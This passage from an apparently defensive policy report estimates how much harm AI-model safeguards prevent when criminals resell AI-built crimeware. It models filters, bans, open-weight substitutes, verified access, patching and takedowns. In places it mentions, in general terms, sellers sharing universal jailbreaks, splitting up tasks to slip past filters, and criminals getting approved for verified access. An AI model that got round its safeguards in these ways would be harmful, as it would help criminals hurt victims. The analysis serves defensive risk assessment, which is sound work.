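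Criminals' spending also suggests that free models can't fully replace paid ones. Trellix found a buyer paying suppliers up to $35 for a stolen login session to a top-tier Claude account. Some of the eventual users may just want cheap access for ordinary work, but there would be less demand for stolen accounts if free models did every job equally well.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove the ability itself

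Refusal training offers little protection once people can download a model and alter it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing its model in October 2026, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

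Removing the material lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. The effect may have been so small because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse for everyone else.

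Restoring a skill the model lacks should be harder than removing its refusals, because someone would have to teach it the skill. It's unclear how much harder, since attack techniques are widely documented and people can train an open-weight model further. The test score also doesn't show whether crimeware sellers need the tasks the model can no longer do.

Weakening the best free alternative can reduce the replaceable share, but only for tasks that the next-best model can't do either. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot published its model's files on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index.

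### Why the share changes over time

As open-weight models improve, a seller refused by a leading model can get more of what they wanted from an open one. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites evidence that the best open-weight models can trail closed models by only months on tests of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Released models also remain available, so once people can build a tool with a free model, refusals by other models can no longer keep that tool from a seller who is able to use the free one.

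Suppose leading models become able to build a new kind of tool, and a seller asks for it some months later. If every leading model refuses, the seller waits until an open-weight model can do the job, and the tool then does harm at the same steady rate as it would have done earlier. The refusal prevents only the harm during the wait. Over the twelve months after the request, the replaceable share would be:

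| When the seller asks | Open-weight models four months behind | Open-weight models seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as leading models can build the tool | 67% | 42% |
| Three months later | 92% | 67% |
| Six months later | 100% | 92% |

A refusal therefore prevents the most harm when a model has just gained an ability. Refusing the same requests a year later may prevent almost nothing. A developer that measured the replaceable share in 2025 can't assume that figure still holds for the same tool in late 2026.

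The table probably overstates the share for unskilled sellers. It assumes they switch as soon as an open-weight model is good enough, but forum members found such models slow and awkward to use. Some would give up, and others would take months longer to find a suitable model.

Nobody has measured the replaceable share directly, so an estimate should use a low and a high value. Reasonable values are 60% and 95% for ordinary ransomware, which has working free equivalents, and 20% and 70% for a tool that only the newest models can help build. The 20% figure allows for sellers who never switch.

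## Combine the parts into one estimate

In the additive case, where harm grows with the number of tools, one formula combines the separate estimates:

net harm = tools made × reach × harm per user per month × useful life in months × (1 − replaceable share)

Without the last term, the formula gives gross harm, which is all the harm criminals do with the tools. Net harm is the part that would not have happened without the tools.

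### The additive case

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Twenty sellers each make 200 attempts a year, and the developer bans nobody. Each tool reaches 50 criminals, who each do $2,000 of harm a month for six months, so each tool leads to $600,000 of harm. The replaceable share is 80%.

| | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools made | 17.3 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
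| Gross harm | $10.4 million | $2.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Net harm | $2.08 million | $0.44 million | $1.64 million |

Cutting q to a tenth reduces the number of tools by 79% but reduces harm by only 16%, because most criminals find another way to cause it.

The $2,000 is an average, and individual results could be very uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) assumes, for illustration, that a successful ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business does $550,000 of harm. One such attack would produce nearly all the harm estimated for a tool in this example, even if the other 49 users achieved nothing.

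Bans reduce the value of better filters. With a detection rate of 5% and five accounts per seller, the average number of tools is 12.0 at the higher q and 1.9 at the lower. The cut in q then prevents $1.2 million in harm instead of $1.64 million, because bans have already stopped some of the sellers. Separate estimates for filters and bans therefore can't be added. The sum of $1.64 million for the cut in q and $0.63 million for bans is $2.27 million, but together they prevent $1.85 million.

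### The saturated case

If one lasting tool can serve every buyer, the estimate depends on how much of the year that tool exists. If the twenty sellers spread their 4,000 attempts evenly over the year, the expected share of the first year with a tool available is:

1 − (1 − e^(−4000q)) / (4000q)

This is 97.5% when q is 1% and 75.5% when q is 0.1%. Lowering q from 1% to 0.1% therefore reduces first-year harm by 23%, as found earlier, entirely through delay.

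Suppose the market has 400 buyers who each do $2,000 of harm a month, or $9.6 million a year. Gross harm in the first year falls from $9.4 million to $7.2 million. With a replaceable share of 80%, the cut in q prevents about $0.4 million of harm, a quarter of what it prevents in the additive case.

The benefit fades quickly if the tool keeps working. In the second year, the market would be without a tool for less than 0.5% of the time, so the reduction over two years is only 11%. If each tool fails after six months and sellers start work on a replacement only then, the same cut reduces harm by 30% in the long run. If sellers keep trying to make a replacement while the old tool still works, they will often have one ready when it fails, and the reduction is about 14%.

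Most markets will lie between the two cases. For ordinary crimeware, the saturated figure should probably get more weight, since a few exploit kits dominated their market in 2012 and forum members now complain they can't make money from their AI-assisted projects. A new kind of tool with no competitors is closer to the additive case at first.

### Vary one input at a time

Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows which unknowns affect the estimate most. The table shows the results for the additive example, in which the cut in q prevents $1.64 million of net harm.

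| Input | Values tried | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per user per month | $200 to $20,000 | $0.16 million to $16.4 million |
| Reach | 4 to 200 users | $0.13 million to $6.6 million |
| Useful life | 2 to 24 months | $0.55 million to $6.6 million |
| Replaceable share | 95% to 60% | $0.41 million to $3.3 million |

The ranges for reach and the replaceable share come from the earlier estimates for ordinary crimeware. The low end of two months is close to the 53 days an average computer stayed vulnerable on the faster patching curve, and the high end of 24 months allows for tools that stay popular for years. The range for harm per user has the least evidence. It corresponds roughly to a range from one $550,000 attack for every ten tools to ten such attacks per tool.

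The starting value of q has a different effect. A tenfold cut prevents $0.32 million if q starts at 10%, $1.64 million at 1%, $0.39 million at 0.1% and $0.04 million at 0.01%. When q starts at 10%, nearly every seller gets a tool even after the cut, and when it starts at 0.01%, hardly any do even before it. The example therefore starts near the value at which a tenfold cut prevents the most, and a developer whose q is much higher or lower should expect the same cut to prevent less.

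Harm per user adds the most uncertainty to the dollar estimate, followed by reach. Setting all four inputs in the table to their lowest or highest values at once gives a range of about $1,100 to $526 million. That range is too wide to be useful, and its extremes are unlikely. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are independent and lognormal (they vary by multiples), the 90% range for the result is about $25,000 to $23 million. Harm per user then accounts for 45% of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and reach for another 33%.

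In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated how AI would change one ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Across its nine scenarios, however, the study found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in total risk.

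A developer may only need to know what percentage of the harm a safeguard prevents, which is easier to estimate than the total harm. In the additive case, reach, harm per user and useful life cancel out as long as the safeguard doesn't change them, so the cut in q reduces harm by 16% whether each user does $200 or $20,000 of damage a month. With q fixed, the main unknowns are the replaceable share and the type of market. Lowering the replaceable share from 95% to 60% raises the reduction from 4% to 32%, while a saturated market lowers it from 16% to under 5% in the first year.

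### When a few tools do most of the harm

The example gives every tool 50 users, but most real tools would have far fewer and a few would have many more. Suppose nine in ten tools reach four users and one in ten reaches 464. The average is still 50, so the expected harm doesn't change, but the actual harm in most years isn't close to it.

At a q of 0.1%, expected gross harm is $2.2 million a year, which is the average of two very different outcomes. There is a 69% chance that no popular tool gets made in a given year, and gross harm then averages only $0.16 million. In the other 31% of years, it averages $6.7 million.

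This makes it risky to judge a safeguard by comparing one year with the next. Even at a q of 1%, there is a 16% chance that no popular tool appears. There is therefore a 5% chance that no popular tool appears in the year before the improvement and at least one appears in the year after, so that harm rises even though the safeguard works as intended.

The chance of a very bad year is a better measure in such a market. When q is cut, the chance that gross harm exceeds $5 million falls from 84% to 31%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* suggests reporting this kind of probability because decision-makers may find it more useful than an average. It also suggests estimating rare, extreme losses separately because experts struggle to account for them when estimating a mean.

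The example's figure of 464 users may be unrealistically high, since even LockBit had only 193 affiliates at its peak. If the popular tools reached 200 users instead, average reach would fall to about 24, and the cut in q would prevent $0.8 million of harm.

A larger problem arises if the safeguards fail to stop the sellers who make popular tools. Suppose two of the twenty sellers are skilled enough to make tools with 464 users each, and the other eighteen make tools with four users each. All twenty start with a q of 1%. Better safeguards cut q to 0.1% for the eighteen but don't affect the two. The average number of tools falls from 17.3 to 5.0, but gross harm falls only from $10.4 million to $9.8 million, and the net harm prevented is $0.12 million instead of $1.64 million.

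The formula can't show this because it multiplies averages, which is valid only if the inputs are unrelated. Reach and useful life are also related, since antivirus companies tend to find widely used tools sooner. Multiplying the highest reach by the longest useful life therefore usually overstates the harm. If there is any evidence of such links, it is better to calculate the harm separately for skilled and unskilled sellers, or for popular and obscure tools, and add the results.

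### Whether published models allow for resale

Several research groups have published methods for estimating harm from test results. Most can be adapted for resale, but none covers it fully.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by how long they delay a criminal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a developer pays skilled testers to get past its safeguards and records how many harmful requests each of them completes over time. The main test adds time to a tester's score whenever the safeguards would have banned the tester's account, instead of actually banning it. A second group of testers measures how long a ban delays someone.

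The developer then calculates annual risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from a success, and the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long people are willing to spend. If safeguards lengthen a project from ten weeks to fifteen, and half of the people who would have finished it give up, the safeguards prevent half of the harm that group would have caused.

Resale weakens this argument because buyers spend no time getting past the safeguards. Sellers may also be willing to spend longer on it than people who want a tool only for themselves. At GTG-5004's price of $400, 50 copies would bring in $20,000, which could pay for many extra weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts by novices, and their model has no term for a finished tool that other criminals use. A developer could include resale by setting the damage from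 each success to $600,000, the total for one tool in the example above. Their model would then fit the additive case, but it would still overstate the harm from further tools in a saturated market.

Their plan for responding to new jailbreaks has a related weakness. In one simulation, risk exceeds the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that fixes the problem within one month acts in time. This works if criminals need access to the model for weeks or months. But if a seller finishes a program in the first week, buyers can keep using it for months after the fix. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

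*Toward Quantitative Modeling* multiplies the number of criminals, their attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. It assumes that criminals have full access to the model's abilities, because determined attackers could get past most safeguards when it was written. It suggests that later versions multiply the result by the chance that a criminal gains access. With resale, using one seller's chance for every buyer could greatly understate how many buyers end up with a tool. At a q of 0.1%, each of the twenty sellers has an 18% chance of getting a tool, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will have something to sell.

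The study includes resale in one scenario, in which a criminal steals passwords and sells them to others. It models the thefts in detail but only roughly estimates the buyers' ransomware attacks. It proposes linking models in future, so that the result of the model of the seller's thefts feeds into a model of the buyers' attacks. The formula for the additive case is a simple version of that idea.

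Anterola and colleagues multiply the volume of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success, then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) provides their baseline of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, or $39.3 billion with safety filters. Apart from the baseline, most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgments, so the totals illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

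They adjust for safety filters with a fixed multiplier for each class of attacker, from 0.45 to 0.60. With resale, the right multiplier depends on the market as well as the filter. Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% corresponds to a multiplier of 0.21 in the additive case and 0.77 in the first year of the saturated case. They also calculate that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. For the twenty sellers, that reduction would require cutting q from 1% to about one in 15,000 in the additive case and one in 135,000 in the saturated case.

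The closest published parallel to the saturated case is in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which studies worms (programs that spread by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. For each of five classes of attacker, the paper estimates the chance p that the class is both able and willing to launch a major worm in a given year. It calculates the chance of at least one attack as one minus the product of the (1 − p) terms, then multiplies this by the damage from one attack. It doesn't add the chances, because that would count a year more than once if several classes attacked in it.

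This approach suits worms because one operator can do enormous damage. But the formula treats the classes as independent, and a sold or leaked exploit could make several of them capable at once. If each class's average chance of attacking stayed the same, attacks would then be more clustered and more years would have none, as happens when sellers use the same jailbreak. The estimate also stops at the first major attack, so it leaves out later copycat attacks.

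Halstead and Righetti also surveyed small groups of security experts and forecasters. Most estimates assumed that developers released the models openly without safeguards. The median respondent thought that keeping models proprietary and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, but some argued that a later open release would undo much of the benefit of giving defenders a head start. In this report's terms, those respondents expected the replaceable share to rise.

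Bayesian networks, which map how one uncertain event changes the probability of another, could represent some of these links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for setting limits on AI cyber risk and works through a phishing case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats them as one of two main approaches, alongside estimates built from scenarios. A network for resale could include the chance that a universal jailbreak is circulating, which would raise every seller's q at once. It would still need figures for reach and harm per user, the two largest unknowns.

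Breaking the problem into parts may not improve the answer. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the scenario method, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. Halstead and Righetti tried both methods, and the median answers broadly agreed on the order of magnitude. Asking directly is quicker and avoids errors in the risk model's structure. But when an expert gives only a single figure, readers can't tell whether it includes resale, or whether the expert was imagining a typical tool or a famous one.

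### Common errors

**Adding estimates together can count the same victims or users twice.** Stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, so the same attack can appear in one estimate for password theft and another for ransomware. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap in their model, which adds the categories as if they were separate. Users can also overlap when one criminal buys several tools. One sign of this error is a total larger than the market could plausibly be. At a q of 1%, the additive example implies 866 users, more than the roughly 700 affiliates estimated for eight established ransomware services. Twenty unknown sellers are unlikely to attract that many separate customers, so either a reach of 50 is too high or many of the users are the same people.

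Some estimates treat listings as sales, counting adverts without evidence of buyers. Multiplying the assumed sales by the price usually exposes this error. If each of the 17.3 tools sold 50 copies at $400, the sellers would earn about $346,000 in a year. The malware listings that van Wegberg and colleagues studied brought in at least $57,598 over about six years. Their data miss many sales, so a higher figure is possible, but an estimate six times as large for a single year would need evidence of purchases.

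**Treating famous leaks as typical.** This error occurs when a reach figure is based only on well-known tools. If Citadel's possible 280 customers replaced the 50 users in the example, the estimated harm prevented would rise from $1.64 million to $9.2 million without any new evidence about the sellers. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits as a natural experiment, because government-backed attackers used them in two huge worm attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, within months. That leak is good evidence of what a rare, powerful exploit can do, but not of how far an ordinary leaked tool spreads.

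An estimate wrongly assumes a constant replaceable share if it gives one share with no date or carries an old figure into later years. In the earlier example with open-weight models seven months behind, the share rose from 42% to 92% in half a year. At those shares, the $8.2 million cut in gross harm prevents $4.8 million of net harm at first and $0.7 million six months later.

The supply of alternatives also changes quickly. In July 2026, the security vendor ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails. ThreatDown and 10a Labs counted in different ways, so comparing their figures doesn't give a growth rate, and neither count shows how many of the models can write working malware. Whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, a developer should therefore test whether it can build the tool in question and recalculate the replaceable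 share.

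## Decide where to add protection

A model's developer can mainly change how many tools sellers make and, if a product needs upkeep, how long it lasts. Security companies, software maintainers and the police can change the other factors. In the additive example with q at 1%, halving q reduces harm by only 27%, because most sellers still get a tool, while halving reach or useful life reduces it by 50%. With q at 0.1%, halving q reduces harm by 48%, almost as much as halving reach or useful life.

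Measures that shorten tools' useful life can also reach the alternatives criminals switch to after a refusal, because a patch blocks every tool that relies on the same flaw. In the example, cutting q to a tenth prevented $1.64 million of net harm. Shortening the useful life of all tools, including the alternatives, by a fifth would prevent $2.1 million, a fifth of the $10.4 million gross harm.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
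|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | Attempt success rate | Blocked security work | Sellers share a jailbreak or split up the work |
| Verified access | How strict filters can be for everyone else | Paperwork and waiting for defenders | A criminal gets approved or takes over an approved account |
| Sharing indicators | Useful life | Investigators' time | The seller rebuilds the tool |
| Early access for defenders | Useful life of exploits | Extra work for software maintainers | Flaws are found faster than people can fix them |
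| Faster patching | Useful life of exploits | Testing and interruptions | Some owners never install updates |
| Arrests and takedowns | Reach and upkeep | Long investigations | Services return, and sold copies still work |

### Verified access for security work

Verified access lets a developer filter strictly by default and relax the filters for people it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

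| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

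Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide a registration number and attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication. No tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks.

The programme also limits the damage from stolen API keys. Keys in the Defense Access tier must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier won't allow them at all. The two higher tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off.

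Identity checks show who somebody is, but not what they intend. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Bounty hunters are among the people Defense Access is for.

One wrong approval matters much more in a saturated market than in an additive one. Suppose stricter filters cut q from 1% to 0.1% for nineteen of the twenty sellers, but the twentieth is wrongly approved and gets a tool immediately. The average number of tools falls by 74%, compared with 79% if no seller is wrongly approved. The filters keep most of their benefit in the additive case, but in the saturated case they prevent almost nothing until the approved seller's tool stops working.

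Close monitoring of approved users reduces this risk. Anthropic generally requires these users to let it retain their data, though some organisations have an exemption for internal use.

The burden falls most heavily on small teams. Researchers working alone can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. This is only one person's experience, and Red Team reviews take far longer. Developers could measure the burden better by reporting what share of blocked cyber requests came from people they later verified.

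OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April 2026 restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders.

A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. A customer can't ask such a product to write an exploit. A detailed description of an unpatched flaw still helps an attacker, though, so it matters whether the customer owns the code being scanned.

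### Sharing what the developer knows

A developer can't recall a program but may still have the code in its records. Security companies can use that code to write a signature before they find the program in an attack.

In the earlier detection example, 50 criminals made an average of 1,250 attacks before a signature stopped their tool. If the developer sends the tool to security companies on the day customers start using it, the average falls by 80%, to the 250 attacks made while the companies prepare the signature. If the developer does this for only half of such tools, the average falls by 40%.

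Few measures could prevent so much harm with so little effort once a tool exists, but the example assumes that a signature stops the tool completely. A seller could have AI agents rebuild the tool after each detection, as GTG-20006 did. Developers should therefore also share a description of how the tool behaves, because its behavior is harder to change than its file. They will have nothing to share if they never notice the seller, or if the customer's agreement prevents them from keeping data.

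The companies that receive the files could test this measure without a forecast by recording whether their products already detected the files and how many later attacks the new signatures blocked.

### Finding and fixing flaws first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its strongest model so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a comparable one. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Checking, reporting and fixing the vulnerabilities was harder than finding them.

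On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be wrong. The dashboard also leaves out anything partners fixed in their own products.

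Outside assessments are less favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger lists only some of the findings and is updated in batches, which may explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, confirmed six of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

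VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. It doubts that these flaws are much use to criminals. That may be true, but a flaw may also go unexploited because it was fixed before criminals learned of it. A better test would compare these flaws with ones of similar severity that other people found in similar software.

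Finding more vulnerabilities won't shorten the useful life of exploits much while repairs are so slow. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for the model's work, which can include writing patches, but maintainers still have to review the results.

Owners then have to install the patches. On the earlier curve based on Qualys data, computers are vulnerable for an average of 53 days in the first year. If the owners who patch did so twice as fast, the average would fall to 43 days, or by 19%. Halving the share of computers that never get patched, which is 9% on this curve, would cut the average to about 38 days, or by 29%. Automatic updates and replacing unsupported devices may therefore help more than asking organisations that already patch to do it faster.

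Patching would do less against ransomware like GTG-5004's, for which backups and behavioural detection matter more.

### What happened after arrests and takedowns

In October 2013, Russian police arrested Paunch, the pseudonymous developer of the Blackhole exploit kit. Updates stopped, use of the kit fell sharply, and some customers moved to rivals such as Magnitude. Blackhole depended on regular updates, so losing its developer affected even customers who already had the files. But a fall in one kit's use doesn't show that total attacks fell.

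The evidence is better for booters, services that flood a website or home internet connection with traffic for a small fee. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested whether police action reduced these attacks. They counted weekly attacks using decoy computers that booters tried to recruit, and compared the counts with those expected from the season and the long-term trend. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used similar methods and four sets of attack data to study a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

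Multiplying the fall in attacks by its duration shows roughly how many weeks' worth of attacks each action prevented.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seized the Webstresser booter and arrested its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
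| FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seized domains of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| Police seized domains of 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | Close to none |

Even the most effective of these actions prevented less than 8% of a year's attacks. Closing the advertising section of a forum reduced attacks more than taking down one large booter, probably because it affected every seller who relied on the forum to find customers.

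These estimates may be somewhat high. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. But differences between countries support their explanation. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the US and several European countries, but not clearly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, apparently in retaliation. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the fall after December 2022 is an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

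Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized the following May returned, in a median of 42 hours. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, but total attacks recovered within about six weeks. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site visited more than one, so many users already knew of other booters.

The seizures had some lasting effects. The other 23 booters from December did not return, and two of their operators said openly that they were leaving the business. Forum members also became less likely to describe booters as legal.

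Discouraging buyers can be cheaper than chasing sellers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning UK users that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing while those on the US continued to rise. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after they ended. Many customers of booter services, which sell these attacks, were young and thought the services were legal, so a similar warning would probably have less effect on people buying ransomware.

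Payment is another weak point. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large booter, in which only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after they could no longer use PayPal. The service probably remained profitable.

LockBit is closer to the crimeware in the estimate. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency and its partners seized the ransomware group's main administration system, its source code, its website for publishing stolen data, and information about 194 affiliates. *LockBit Locked down*, an account by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that the group was naming victims on a new site within days but said it would need time to rebuild its network of affiliates.

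BestHub's *Operation Cronos* reports that 69 of the 194 affiliates remained, a fall of 64%. That figure comes from a secondary source, and affiliates who left could have joined another group. But the many "newbie" accounts in LockBit's leaked database also suggest lasting damage.

Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly that the operation worked because it combined several measures and publicised the agency's actions. Foster has an interest in praising his agency's work, but his explanation fits the evidence. Seizing a server protects victims only until the group rents another one, whereas affiliates who fear that the police know their names have a reason to stay away from the group.

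Booters and LockBit also show takedowns under favourable conditions, because customers depended on the operators' servers, as buyers of finished programs do not.

### Limit access or use the delay to prepare

Some people want to keep dangerous AI abilities from criminals for as long as possible, while others expect these abilities to spread and want to use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues for preparation. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model files and strengthening safeguards.

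The best argument for limiting access starts from three points Toner accepts: advanced AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, and present defences could not reliably stop them. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, reducing the number of people with access is safer than hoping that every hospital and power company prepares in time. The Glasswing figures support this, because maintainers had patched few of the reported flaws even with months of warning.

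Toner replies that the controls would become harder to enforce over time. Governments can realistically track who builds the most advanced model at any moment, because doing so takes enormous computing power. But a criminal needs only a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Within a couple of years, a task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer. Permanently keeping criminals from reaching that level would mean monitoring more and more people, with less and less success.

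The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but controlling them still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner instead proposes that governments and companies use the adaptation buffer to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools and plan for recovery. But the buffer may be too short. Even if maintainers made all 629 patches in Glasswing's first seven months, they averaged about 90 a month. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than four years, far longer than open-weight models need to catch up. Some of those reports won't need a patch and the pace could rise, but it would have to rise a great deal for maintainers to finish in time.

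Toner acknowledges that preparation might fail if AI advances very quickly. She supports limited delays, such as keeping leading models private for months or years before similar ones become freely available, but objects to controls meant to last indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

Another argument for limiting access is that defenders with the best models can always stay ahead of criminals with older ones. Toner thinks this works in some cases. It works less well when defence depends on people installing updates, because a better model doesn't protect computers that nobody updates.

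Restrictions on writing crimeware prevent less harm once free models can write it equally well, but they still obstruct defenders. Developers should therefore set a date to review each restriction, and relax it if criminals can do the same work elsewhere by then. They should also plan how to use the delay the restriction causes, and make someone responsible for getting security fixes written and installed.

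### Choose by market and type of tool

Two rows of this table apply to each tool, one for its kind of market and one for whether it is a maintained product or a finished program.

| Situation | Where to add protection first | What to add next | What helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive case | Filters and bans, to reduce the number of tools | Checks that stop banned sellers from returning | Pursuing one minor seller |
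| Saturated case | Patching and behavioural detection that work against every tool | Very strict filters on abilities that free models lack | Modest cuts in q |
| Maintained product | Bans, arrests and server seizures that interrupt upkeep | Sharing how the product behaves, so that rebuilding it is less use | Signatures for a single version |
| Finished program | Filters that stop it from being made | Sending the developer's copy to security companies | Bans and arrests after the sale |
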